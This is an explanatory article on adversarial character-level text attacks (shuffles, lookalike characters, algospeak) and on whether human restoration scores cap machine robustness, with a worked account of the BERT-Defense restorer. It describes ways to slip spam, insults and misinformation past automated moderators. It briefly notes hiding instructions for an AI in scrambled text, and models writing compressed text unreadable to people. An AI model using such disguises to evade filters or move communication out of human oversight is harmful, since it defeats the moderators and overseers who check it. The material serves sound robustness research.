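# Human Performance as an Upper Bound for Machine Robustness to Adversarial Text

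## Adversarial text and the comparison with human readers

Adversarial text is writing that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer program misreads it but people can still understand it. For example, a spam filter that blocks messages about mortgages may let through one about a "mort gage", though the recipient still knows what the sender is selling. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, study such alterations to find weaknesses in their programs and build defences. To judge a defence, they need to know roughly how well anyone could read the altered text, so they often pay a group of people to work out the original sentences and treat their score as the most that anyone should expect of a machine.

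Spammers were altering text in this way before most researchers took an interest. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng (2005) listed disguised words from real junk mail, such as "r.efina.nce" for "refinance" and "vjaggra" for "viagra". People read these with little difficulty, but most content-based filters could not recognise them. Abusive posters do the same to get insults such as "!d10t" past automatic moderation, and forged web addresses replace a real letter with a lookalike character (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019, *Text Processing Like Humans Do*). Disguising text is not always malicious. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) note that online communities under automated censorship also misspell words so that they can keep talking.

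Whether people can still read disguised text depends on the reader as well as the writer. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew up rules for disguising Korean from examples on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. Their English analogues include "krazy kat" and "h@te sp33ch". Native speakers read the Korean versions easily, but someone halfway through a Korean course might not.

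### Kinds of alteration

Researchers usually classify attacks by the size of the unit that changes. A character-level attack inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters. A word-level attack replaces one word with another, typically a synonym. A sentence-level attack paraphrases the sentence, reorders it or adds distracting material. The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), for example, classifies typos as character-level but some misspellings as word-level.

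Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, use a coarser division that matters more here. Their "low-level" attacks alter characters and often leave text visibly broken, while "high-level" attacks leave normal-looking text that a program gets wrong. Restoration, or recovering the original sentence from the altered one, makes sense mainly for low-level attacks, because a reader who sees a good paraphrase has nothing to repair and can't tell that the wording was changed.

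Low-level attacks are also easier to carry out. An attacker usually needs repeated access to a program's output to find a synonym that flips its decision, whereas anyone on a forum can type an underscore in the middle of a word. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) call an attacker who knows nothing about the target program "blind", and argue in *BERT-Defense* that blind attacks are the most realistic kind on social media.

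Researchers agree less about what makes an alteration adversarial. The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker can change pixels so slightly that nobody sees the difference. Text has no equivalent, because, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out, two different strings of letters are never quite indistinguishable. Some papers use a weaker version of the image standard. *FLEX* (2025), for instance, describes text attacks as "not very noticeable to humans". That description doesn't fit obvious alterations such as "h@te sp33ch". For these, the working standard is that people can still read the text, whether or not they notice the alteration.

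Morris and colleagues propose four constraints that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: preserving the meaning, preserving the grammar, staying close to the original spelling, and not looking suspicious. Character-level attacks generally do not preserve grammar. They preserve meaning only as long as human readers can correct the misspellings, so the definition of such an attack depends partly on what readers can do.

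### The ten attacks of the Zéroe benchmark

Eger and Benz built Zéroe, a standard set of low-level attacks, by looking for every kind of alteration that people should be able to withstand. They report nine attacks in their abstract but list ten in their catalogue. They demonstrate each one on the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless."

| Attack | What it does | Result | Why people should cope |
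|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Scrambles a word's letters except the first and last | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels. | Readers can understand words whose end letters stay put |
| Full shuffle | Scrambles all the letters | idaAasvrler tstkaac are harmless. | No such assumption |
| Intruders | Inserts symbols or spaces into words | … at:ta:ck:s are h}ar}m}less. (Spaces break up the first word.) | Common on social media as a way round censorship |
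| Disemvowelling | Removes the vowels | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss. | Familiar from text messages |
| Truncation | Cuts the last letter | Adversaria attack are harmles. | Word endings are easy to predict from beginnings |
| Segmentation | Runs words together | Adversarial attacksare harmless. | People learn in infancy to split a stream of language into words |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces letters with neighbours on the keyboard | Adverssrial attaxks are harmless. | Resembles ordinary typing errors |
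| Natural typos | Substitutes real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history | Adversarial attacs rae harmless. | People made these errors in the first place |
| Phonetic | Respells words by sound | Advorcariel attaks are harmless. | The pronunciation stays roughly the same |
| Visual | Swaps letters for lookalikes | Ädusrsarīał aṯtacķṣ āre häruplēs. | Readers recognise similar shapes |

The last column is the weak part of the catalogue. It relies on earlier research into reading and on everyday writing habits, which sometimes provide less support than they seem to. For the inner shuffle, Eger and Benz cite a 2006 paper by Keith Rayner and colleagues, *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres: There is a cost*. Readers who can understand jumbled words may still read them more slowly or less accurately. Full shuffle does not meet the catalogue's own condition, but Eger and Benz include it "for completeness"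 and do not expect people to be very robust to it. Human scores on full shuffle and on keyboard typos therefore mean different things, even though both attacks are in the same benchmark.

### The perturbation level

The perturbation level *p*, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how strongly an attack alters a sentence. In Zéroe it is the target share of words to alter, so at *p* = 0.3 the target is 30%. The attacking program goes through the words in random order, attacks each with probability *p*, and stops when it reaches the target or runs out of words. Because it can fall short of the target but not exceed it, the average share altered is somewhat below *p*. For a ten-word sentence at *p* = 0.3, the limit is three words and the average is about 2.4.

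Several attacks need a further setting for how much of each chosen word to alter, and Eger and Benz reuse *p* there, which has a large effect. If the program reaches its full target in a sentence of ten five-letter words, then at *p* = 0.3 truncation removes one letter from each of three words, while the visual attack replaces about 4.5 letters. At *p* = 0.8 truncation removes eight letters and the visual attack replaces about 32 of the 50. Eger and Benz warn that their attacks are not directly comparable.

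The meaning of *p* also differs between papers. The earlier visual attack of Eger and colleagues changes each character independently with probability *p*, without first choosing words, so *p* = 0.3 changes about 15 of those 50 letters. Keller and colleagues judged Zéroe's phonetic attack too weak and wrote their own, in which *p* controls how readily the program picks an unusual spelling for a sound. A statement that people restored a certain number of sentences at *p* = 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack and version they faced.

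### Repairing the text or hardening the classifier

Most of the programs under attack are classifiers, which assign a label such as "spam" or "toxic" to text. A defender can clean the text before it reaches the classifier, or build a classifier that labels the altered text correctly.

Pruthi and colleagues clean the text with a word recogniser placed in front of the classifier. It takes in the whole sentence and predicts the correct form of each word. Because they train the recogniser separately, it can serve many classifiers and can learn from unlabelled text that a program has misspelled. Lee and Ng's spam system similarly treated the intended letters as a hidden sequence and computed the most probable one, given the visible characters and a dictionary. More recently, *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a large language model to clean the text and explain each change, for example by flagging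 "gurl" as a disguise for "girl".

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which adds altered sentences, with their correct labels, to its training examples. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) instead group words that share possible typos and give each group a single code. The classifier receives only these codes. For example, the string "aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt", but if both words have the same code, the classifier doesn't have to determine which was meant. However, it then can't distinguish "at" from "aunt" even in text without typos, so Jones and colleagues have to balance resistance to typos against the loss of such distinctions. Another method, DiffuseDef, leaves the text unchanged and removes noise from the classifier's numerical representation of it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) recommends DiffuseDef as the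 main baseline for testing a newer family of text attacks.

Keller and colleagues concede in a footnote that a separate repair stage is not entirely satisfactory, since a classifier should ideally withstand attacks innately, as people do. They nevertheless tested restoration, partly because it makes comparison with people easier. People and programs get the same damaged sentence and have to restore the original, and anyone who can read and type the language can take part. Eger and colleagues had chosen a recovery task for a related reason, because asking people to label parts of speech would have required trained annotators. Restoration also has a definite correct answer, the original sentence, whereas the correct label for a toxic comment is usually somebody's judgement.

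Restoration is also harder than classification. Pruthi and colleagues use a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A classifier that couldn't interpret the misspellings "beuatiful" or "dwnbeat" could still get the right label from "triumph". A restorer has to recover every word, and to correct "aut" it has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between "at" and "aunt". People and programs can therefore score poorly on restoration and still classify text well. Lee and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks in their Korean dataset.

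### Human baseline and human ceiling

The use of humans as a benchmark follows from the definition of an adversarial attack. Eger and Benz describe such attacks as changes designed "to fool machines but not humans". If people can read the altered text by definition, their performance seems to be the upper limit, and a machine that matches it has no room to improve. Keller and colleagues made this comparison when they tested BERT-Defense, their text restoration program, against 27 crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. They remark that humans are "often considered upper bounds" in such settings.

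That remark conflates a measurement with a claim. A *human baseline* is the score that a particular group of people reached under particular conditions, and it could have been different with other readers or more time. A *human ceiling* is the claim that nobody should expect a machine defence to score above that baseline, and this claim needs support beyond the baseline itself.

Human baselines are often hard to interpret even as measurements, because researchers leave out the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports from a neighbouring field, in which programs answer questions about images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for participants and only one gives the screen resolution.

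The ceiling has a longer history in language processing. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, studied programs that decide which meaning of a word is intended, such as whether "sentence" refers to grammar or to prison. They reasoned that researchers can measure such a program only as reliably as human judges can answer, and took agreement among judges as an upper bound. They also noted that this bound depended heavily on the judges' instructions. Later authors tended to repeat the bound as a general truth. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the work that had established it, but neither they nor a professional search service could find any. They did find published systems that scored above human agreement. Richie, Grover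 and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, use simulations to argue that systems can exceed this bound.

The 1992 reasoning does not carry over to restoration. Judges of word meaning supply the answer key, so their disagreements make the key uncertain. In restoration the key is the original sentence, which exists before any reader sees the altered one, and a program could match it where every crowd worker failed. A ceiling on restoration therefore has to rest on the definition of adversarial text, which gives it little support. The definition requires only that people can read the text, not that these 27 people read it as well as anyone or anything could. Taken strictly, it would even make the ceiling pointless, because readers who restored every sentence would have a perfect score, which no machine can beat. The ceiling matters only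 where readers make mistakes, and anyone defending it has to show that the altered text made those mistakes unavoidable and that the readers were not simply hurrying or typing badly.

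## When human restoration is a ceiling for machines

A reader's mistake is unavoidable only if the altered text no longer determines the original. Suppose an attack strips the vowels from a word and leaves "ct". The word was "cat", "cut" or "cot", and the reader knows from similar text that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best policy is to answer "cat" every time, which is right half the time. Skill can't improve on this, because the attack removed the only letter that distinguishes the three words. A reader who instead chooses each word as often as it occurs is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

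### The best possible reader

The same reasoning gives a limit for any attack. Call the original text *x* and the altered string *y*. Their joint probability, P(*x*, *y*), is the chance that the writer started with *x* and the attack turned it into *y*. Someone who sees *y* has to commit to one answer, and is right only when that answer was the original. The *best possible reader* always chooses the original with the largest joint probability. This reader's accuracy is therefore the sum of those largest probabilities over every altered string that can occur:

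$$A^{*} = \sum_{y} \max_{x} P(x, y)$$

If "ct" is the only string that can occur, the sum has a single term, 0.5. No person or program can beat this accuracy on average, though either might score higher by chance on a short test.

Context raises the limit. If the surrounding words show whether the missing word is a verb, and "cut" is always a verb, the reader gets every "cut" right and answers "cat" the rest of the time, for an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.5 = 80%. A sentence such as "The baby slept in the ct" fully identifies the word, and if every sentence did so, the limit would be 100%. Context can never lower the limit, since a reader is free to ignore it. Knowledge of the attack has the same effect, since someone who knows that it removes only vowels can rule out "cart".

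Each doubtful word lowers the chance of restoring a whole sentence. If a sentence has three doubtful words and the best possible reader has an independent 90% chance of restoring each one, the chance of restoring the whole sentence is about 73%.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers can't compute the limit directly. A human score gives them a lower bound on it. If a group of readers restores 70% of the sentences, the best possible reader would restore at least 70%, apart from sampling error. Researchers can't tell from that score how much more a better reader could restore.

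Pooling several readers doesn't raise the limit, so a sentence isn't recoverable just because at least one person restored it. If three people restore "ct" as "cat", "cut" and "cot", one of them is always right, but the limit is still 50% because the text doesn't show which one.

### How ambiguous scrambled English is

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured one source of ambiguity, namely different words that become identical when the order of their letters is lost. They took the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically. "Form" and "from" then look the same, as do "salt" and "slat". Only 1,372 words (about 0.12%) matched another word. When they sorted all the letters, so that "listen" also matched "silent", the number rose to 13,904 (1.27%).

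Those percentages understate how often scrambling makes a word ambiguous, because they count each distinct word once, however common it is. The words that collide under a full shuffle include "with", "who", "how", "there" and "three". Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for the inner shuffle and 36 million for the full shuffle, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. So after a full shuffle, about a third of the words in ordinary English text could be read as a different word when seen without context.

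Context resolves most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word in its original sentence and had BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time for the inner shuffle and 97.01% for the full shuffle. It did badly on a few pairs with similar uses, such as "spectre" and "sceptre". Given "could you give me your number there?", it chose "three" over "there", and a person might also hesitate between the two.

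These figures give a rough estimate of how much a shuffle destroys. BERT gets about 0.09% of running words wrong with the inner shuffle and 1.1% with the full shuffle. If the errors were independent, a reader as good as BERT could restore about 98% of twenty-word sentences with every word inner-shuffled, and about 80% with every word fully shuffled. BERT had an easier task than a reader facing a real attack would, because it saw the rest of each sentence intact, but a stronger reader would resolve more cases than BERT did.

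Even so, the estimate is useful for judging human scores. If crowd workers restored, say, 60% of inner-shuffled sentences, ambiguity could explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest would come from slips, impatience or unfamiliar words, and there is no reason to expect these to limit a machine.

Machines may also leave some available information unused. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared how three Llama language models internally represent a scrambled word and its original. The representations grew closer as the models processed the word, and deleting the rest of the sentence made little difference. The models seemed to work mainly from the letters, whereas people turn to context when the letters are not enough. However, the experiment used only words of at least ten letters. Scrambled words that long can seldom be mistaken for other words, so context had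 little to add, and the result may not apply to pairs such as "form" and "from".

### A limit on what a defence needs to do

The human score is better justified as a limit on what anyone needs from a machine than as a limit on what a machine can read. An insult that its target cannot read does little harm, and a spam message that no customer can decipher sells nothing. A defence is therefore good enough if it recovers everything the audience can read, even if a better reader could recover more.

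The argument depends on the attacker wanting people to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, study such a case in "algospeak", the altered wording that social media users adopt to get past automatic moderation while staying clear to a broad audience. Each further alteration makes detection less likely but loses some readers. Most of the audience can no longer follow the text at what Fillies and colleagues call the "Majority Understandable Modulation" point. An attacker who wants reach has little reason to go past it.

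To estimate such points, they wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each one in seven ways at five strengths. Language models played both the moderator and the audience. For one model, GPT-4o-mini, the results differed greatly by type of disguise. It took an average of 2.7 code words to get half the statements past the model as moderator, but a single code word was enough to make it fail as audience in most cases. With altered spellings, by contrast, the model could still reconstruct most of the words at every strength, but it also still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest strength.

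A disguise doesn't help an attacker if it confuses the audience before it confuses the moderator, so on these figures code words would be a poor choice. Yet they are common, presumably because real audiences know the codes. Fillies and colleagues expect this because their threshold depends on the knowledge that writer and readers share, but they did not test any people.

If the ceiling depends on what the audience can read, the readers tested for a human baseline have to resemble that audience, including in the slang they know. Their average score may also be too low a target. A threat that only a third of its readers can decipher still reaches that third, so a defender may want to match the best readers in the audience.

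The argument fails completely for text that isn't aimed at people. Someone who hides instructions for an AI system in scrambled text doesn't need people to understand it and may prefer that they can't. A low human score on such text therefore doesn't justify accepting a low machine score.

### Checking that the text is still legible

A ceiling based on the audience's ability to read also requires the attack to leave the text readable. Researchers often assume this from a few examples, but Eger and colleagues tested it for their visual attack, VIPER ("visual perturber"). They gave altered sentences to six university employees and students with native or near-native English and asked them to recover the originals. A typical sentence was "Mr. Coffee is a professor at Columbia Law School."

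VIPER replaces each character with probability *p*, and the experiment used three sets of replacements. The easy set only adds a mark above or below a letter, such as a circumflex. Another set includes any character whose official description in Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, names the same letter. The hardest set substitutes characters whose images are most alike pixel by pixel, so it can turn an "h" into a "b", and it also alters digits and punctuation. The readers saw the easy set at *p* = 0.4 and 0.8 and each of the other two at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, along with some unaltered sentences. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences, and no reader saw more than 20 of them.

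Eger and colleagues scored the answers by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They divided this by the length of the longer string to get roughly the share of characters that a reader got wrong. The easy set had almost no effect at any value of *p*. Readers restored 75% of its sentences exactly, and most of their errors were probably copying errors of the kind they also made on unaltered text. Errors on the other two sets rose steadily with *p*, and the pixel-based set was the harder of the two. But even at *p* = 0.8, readers recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition.

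The 93% score is good evidence that the text stayed legible, but weaker evidence about exact restoration, because a reader who gets seven characters in a hundred wrong may restore few long sentences perfectly. Some of the errors may also have been unavoidable. Eger and colleagues found numbers especially hard to recover, and changing a digit to a similar one leaves another plausible number, which context rarely corrects. Six people from a university are also a small and well-educated sample. But a human score is a lower bound, so it is safe to conclude that at least 93% of the characters were recoverable.

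Testing every new attack on people would be slow, so Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, trained models to predict legibility. They first showed crowd workers two altered versions of a word without the original, and the workers marked which was more legible, or that both or neither were legible. The best model, which works from an image of the word, identified legible words with an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) It also picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time.

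A simpler method in the same work failed, which may matter more to anyone setting up a human baseline. Seth and colleagues tried to predict legibility from just the number of letters replaced and how far the result was from the original. The predictions agreed with the researchers' own judgement only 56.7% of the time. So knowing that an attack ran at *p* = 0.3, or changed only two letters, does not establish that people could read the result.

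The models predict legibility judgments from workers who never had to type the word they thought they saw. A worker who confidently misread "horse" as "house" would still have marked the word as legible. The models can help researchers discard hopeless cases before a human test, but they can't replace a restoration task.

Automatic attacks often fail the legibility condition. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a range of attacks to five standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Five crowd workers labelled each altered example that passed an automatic filter, and the example was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label. The filter and the labelling together removed about 90% of the examples, which the abstract says changed the meaning or misled people as well as models.

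The 90% overstates the problem, because the automatic filter removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any person saw them. It removed examples that failed to fool several models or changed too many words, and failing to fool models has no bearing on whether people can read a text. Of the examples that reached people, more than half still failed: 30% to 40% because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because they settled on a different label. The attack that used deliberate typos produced the best results, with far higher agreement among workers than the attacks that swapped in synonyms. When a synonym changes the meaning, the original label is wrong, and neither people nor machines should match it.

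Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, and attributed the plateau to images changed so much that their original labels no longer fit.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the legibility check into a benchmark of disguised Chinese characters. The researchers split characters into their parts or swapped the parts for lookalikes from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") can become 力口, or カロ in Japanese katakana. The researchers kept only disguises that they could read themselves. Two annotators then correctly identified the original characters without context in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts.

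Twelve language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to classify posts containing these disguises as hostile, abusive, benign or too dependent on context to decide. They kept only 75.7% of the judgements they had got right on the undisguised posts. The gap between 99% and 76% doesn't measure the distance to a human ceiling, because the annotators named single characters while the models judged whole posts, and human annotators who labelled the posts often disagreed about them. The 99% does show that the disguises had not destroyed the information, so that can't explain the models' errors.

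### Readers who are able, willing and equally informed

Even for legible text aimed at people, human performance is a good ceiling only if the test readers know the language well, are familiar with the kind of text, and are willing to try. When Seth and colleagues collected their judgements, 686 crowd workers failed the first quality check, many with answers that looked like spam, and the researchers worked with 150 others. A baseline that included those 686 would have measured inattention, and a machine could have beaten it without reading well.

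The people and the machine also need the same information, since a mismatch can favour either side. If a program sees the full sentence and people see only one word, the program's limit is higher than theirs, as the "ct" example showed. The same is true if developers trained the program on an attack that the readers have never met. Comparing an attack-specific defence with unprepared readers therefore measures preparation as well as reading ability.

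Comparisons between people and models should at least use identical inputs, and some researchers now ensure this. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) describes a test in which people get the same scrambled expressions as the models and may not use a dictionary. Complete equality is still impossible because a large language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A ban on dictionaries therefore restricts only the people. Whether that makes a comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Researchers should ban dictionaries to measure how well a forum post's audience reads it unaided, but allow them, along with plenty of time, to measure how much of the original is recoverable.

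### Where machines read more than people

Eger and Benz did not expect people to cope well with full shuffle, which puts the letters of every word in random order, but in 2023 GPT-4 reversed it almost completely. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled 418 sentences this way, turning "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" into "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They took the sentences from news published that spring and summer, so that the models were unlikely to have memorised them. GPT-4 removed about 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and the original sentences.

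Other leading models of the time could handle words with only their inner letters shuffled, but did much worse when the first and last letters moved too. GPT-4 did about equally well in both cases. When it answered questions about fully scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of its original performance. Some clues remained in the scrambled text, however. Capital letters stayed capitalized when they moved, so the "J" in "oJn" still showed which letter came first, and the researchers left numbers unscrambled.

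The result fits the estimate from the British National Corpus, which suggested that context can resolve almost all the ambiguity of a full shuffle. It is evidence against treating a low human score as the limit of what is possible. It does not directly prove that the machine reads better than people, because Cao and colleagues say the task is hard for people but did not test them. Even so, most people who try a paragraph of such text will find it slow work, and programs already outdo people on distorted-text CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result probably underestimates what machines can do.

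More recently, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested people and a machine on the same hard-to-read text in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to compress long passages for another language model and to disregard human readers. The output mixes several languages with emoji, abbreviations and mathematical symbols. It is so unlike ordinary prose that it is very hard for language models to predict. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a standard measure of surprise, rose from about 10 on the original passages to 177 on the compressed ones.

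The researchers chose ten passages with three multiple-choice questions each, and paid university students to answer from either the original or the compressed version. The students were less accurate on the compressed version and rated it as harder. Gemini's accuracy stayed high. In larger tests, models from other companies could also read compressed text, but how well depended on which model had written it. DeepSeek's model kept about 96% of its usual accuracy on text compressed by GPT-5.4, but only 74% on text compressed by Kimi.

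The human test was small, and few students know enough Chinese, German, Japanese and Latin to follow a text that switches between them. A team of linguists might do much better. The students also answered questions, which is easier than restoring every word. But the study shows a machine extracting meaning from text that ordinary educated readers struggle with. The students' score would be a poor target for a defence against such text, since the text is meant to be read by a machine.

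### Where people read more than machines

When the difficulty is visual, however, people have the advantage. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on pictures of words that a person can read at a glance, or nearly so. For English, they chose 100 eight-letter words such as "hardware", printed the first half of each in red and the second half in green, and overlaid the two halves. For Chinese, they cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms in two and joined pieces from different characters.

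Ten people scored 100% on both tasks. GPT-5 had the best model result on the English words, at 20%, and no model got more than 5.2% of the idioms completely right. The models' success also varied by word. Across models and prompts, more than half of the attempts at "keyboard" succeeded, but none at "hardware" did.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The prompts for the English words required answers with "no explanation or thinking", and the more detailed prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", which poorly describes two coloured words on top of each other. Different instructions might have raised the scores, though probably not from 20% to 100%.

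A year later, newer models still failed a similar test. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which each letter position holds two letters, one drawn in thin, sharp outline and the other in soft shading. One image reads "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. Ten participants with no time limit read the outlined text correctly 99.7% of the time and the shaded text 96.3% of the time. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly read the outlined text about as well as people. None read more than 1% of the shaded texts correctly, even when told in the prompt that there were two layers and how to look for the second.

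İncidelen and colleagues found that the gap was as wide as before in their tests. They did not reuse the fused words from 2025, so their result does not show how the newer models would do on those. They also did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

They then shrank the same images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. The thin outlines disappeared, so neither people nor models could read the outlined text. But the models now read the shaded text correctly between 93.7% and 100% of the time, against 98.7% for people. The small image is computed from the large one and contains no extra information, so the best possible reader of the large image must read the shaded text at least as well as any reader of the small one. The models had failed on letters they could recognise, apparently because the sharp outlines dominated. People can get past the outlines by squinting or stepping back, and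 the participants were free to do so. A program that read both the original image and a shrunken copy would get the same benefit, and on these figures it would read the shaded text about as well as the people did.

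## A worked case: a BERT-based defence against 27 crowd workers

In August 2021, Keller and colleagues reported that BERT-Defense, their program for restoring altered text, performed as well as 27 crowd workers. The version that matched them contained rules written for particular attacks, whereas the workers had seen only three solved examples. The experiment is therefore a good case for examining what information each side of such a comparison starts with.

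Keller and colleagues wrote BERT-Defense because existing tools worked poorly against the Zéroe attacks. An ordinary spellchecker corrects one word at a time. Pruthi and colleagues trained their word recogniser only on added, dropped and swapped letters and keyboard mistakes. BERT-Defense needs no training on altered text. It compares damaged words with a dictionary and uses two existing language models, BERT and the first GPT model (2018), to find which candidate words make sense together.

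### From edit distances to probabilities

The program splits the altered sentence at its spaces and compares each string with the about 30,000 entries in BERT's dictionary. These entries are "word pieces", so common words appear whole and rarer ones in parts. The program compares them by edit distance, but also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one edit.

A standard formula called the softmax then converts distances into probabilities. If *d*(*w*) is the distance between the string and word *w*, the probability of *w* is

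$$P(w) = \frac{e^{-d(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{-d(v)}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidates *v*. Each additional edit divides a word's probability by *e*, or about 2.7.

One of the test sentences was "A man ix riding ;n s voat", an altered form of "A man is riding on a boat". The string "voat" is one edit from "boat", "goat" and "coat", and two from "vote". If these were the only candidates, the first three would each have a probability of 0.30 and "vote" would have 0.11, so spelling alone gives no reason to prefer "boat" to "goat" or "coat". In practice, thousands of other entries share the probability, so the real figures are much smaller, but the ratios between these four stay the same.

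The spaces may be wrong too. "Isdriving" could be "driving" with two extra letters, at a distance of 2, or "is" followed by "driving", at a distance of 0. The program therefore also compares word pieces with parts of each string. It adds up the smallest distances for each way of dividing the string, then combines the options into possible versions of the whole sentence, which Keller and colleagues call hypotheses. Another softmax, over the total distances, gives each hypothesis a probability, and the program keeps at most ten hypotheses. In a demonstration in Keller and colleagues' code repository, it turns "Egyp's Muslim BrotherhooRefuse toBackDown" into "egypt muslim brotherhood refuse to back down".

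The sum doesn't penalise extra spaces, which may explain a mistake in another test sentence. The attack had left "airstrikes" intact, but BERT-Defense changed it to "air strikes". Few readers would object to the change, but the sentence counts as a failure under exact scoring.

### Adding context

For each hypothesis, BERT-Defense hides one word piece and has BERT predict it from the others. Because those others may also be damaged, the program gives BERT an average of the numerical representations of all the candidates at each position, weighted by their current probabilities. In place of "voat", for instance, BERT gets a blend in which "boat", "goat" and "coat" have equal weight. BERT was not trained on such blends, but Keller and colleagues found that it handled them sensibly.

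The program converts BERT's predictions into probabilities and multiplies them by those from spelling. The context probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Candidate | Edits from "voat" | Probability from spelling | Probability from context (invented) | Product, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| goat | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
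| coat | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| vote | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

"Boat" now clearly has the highest probability. The program keeps the new probabilities, hides another piece and repeats the process, for twice as many rounds as the hypothesis has pieces. As the guesses improve, they give BERT better context for later rounds.

Context can also lead BERT-Defense to replace a string that looks intact. The "s" in "s voat" is a dictionary entry, so spelling alone favours it over "a" by a factor of 2.7, but the program still chose "a". Sometimes this goes wrong, as when an attack that cut off final letters produced "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" and BERT-Defense restored it as "a large dog running in some grass". It left "dog" in the singular and replaced "Two", which would have led most people to add an "s".

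After the last round, the program takes the most probable piece at each position, which gives one complete sentence per hypothesis. GPT scores how natural each sentence is. The program converts these scores into probabilities, multiplies them by the hypothesis probabilities from the spelling stage, and outputs the sentence with the highest product.

For the boat sentence, BERT-Defense chose "a man is riding in a boat", with "in" instead of the correct "on". The string ";n" is one edit from both words, and "in" fits better with a boat. BERT-Defense doesn't consider keyboard layout, but a person who suspected a typing error might have chosen "on", because the semicolon key is closer to "o" than to "i".

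The procedure approximates the best possible reader, who would choose the sentence with the highest joint probability. This is the chance that someone would write the sentence, multiplied by the chance that the attack would turn it into the visible string. BERT estimates how likely each word is in its place, and edit distance serves as a rough measure of how likely the attack is to have changed that word into the visible one. Multiplying the two makes sense if the attack alters each word independently of its neighbours, which Keller and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption. Edit distance is the weaker part because it treats all edits as equally likely, while few attacks choose their edits that evenly.

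### Rules for particular attacks

The version described so far is attack-agnostic. Keller and colleagues also built an attack-specific version, which they call "domain-specific", by changing how the program calculates distances:

- Replacing a character with a lookalike costs less than one edit. The program draws about 30,000 characters as small bitmaps and compares them with the 26 letters and ten digits. If *S* is the share of matching black pixels, the cost is 3 × (0.8 − *S*), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A match of 80% or more is free, and a match of 60% costs 0.6.
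- Deleting a repeated character costs less, because an attacker may insert the same symbol several times. If a character occurs *f* times in a string, each deletion costs 0.75 to the power *f* − 1. Removing the three brackets from "h}ar}m}less" then costs 1.69 instead of 3.
- Adding a vowel to a string that has none costs 0.3. This puts "drvng" at a distance of 0.6 from "driving" instead of 2.
- Anagrams are close to each other. The anagram distance is 2*m* + 1, where *m* is the number of characters found in only one of the two words. "Ginvdir" is six ordinary edits from "driving", but its anagram distance is 1. The program uses whichever distance is smaller.

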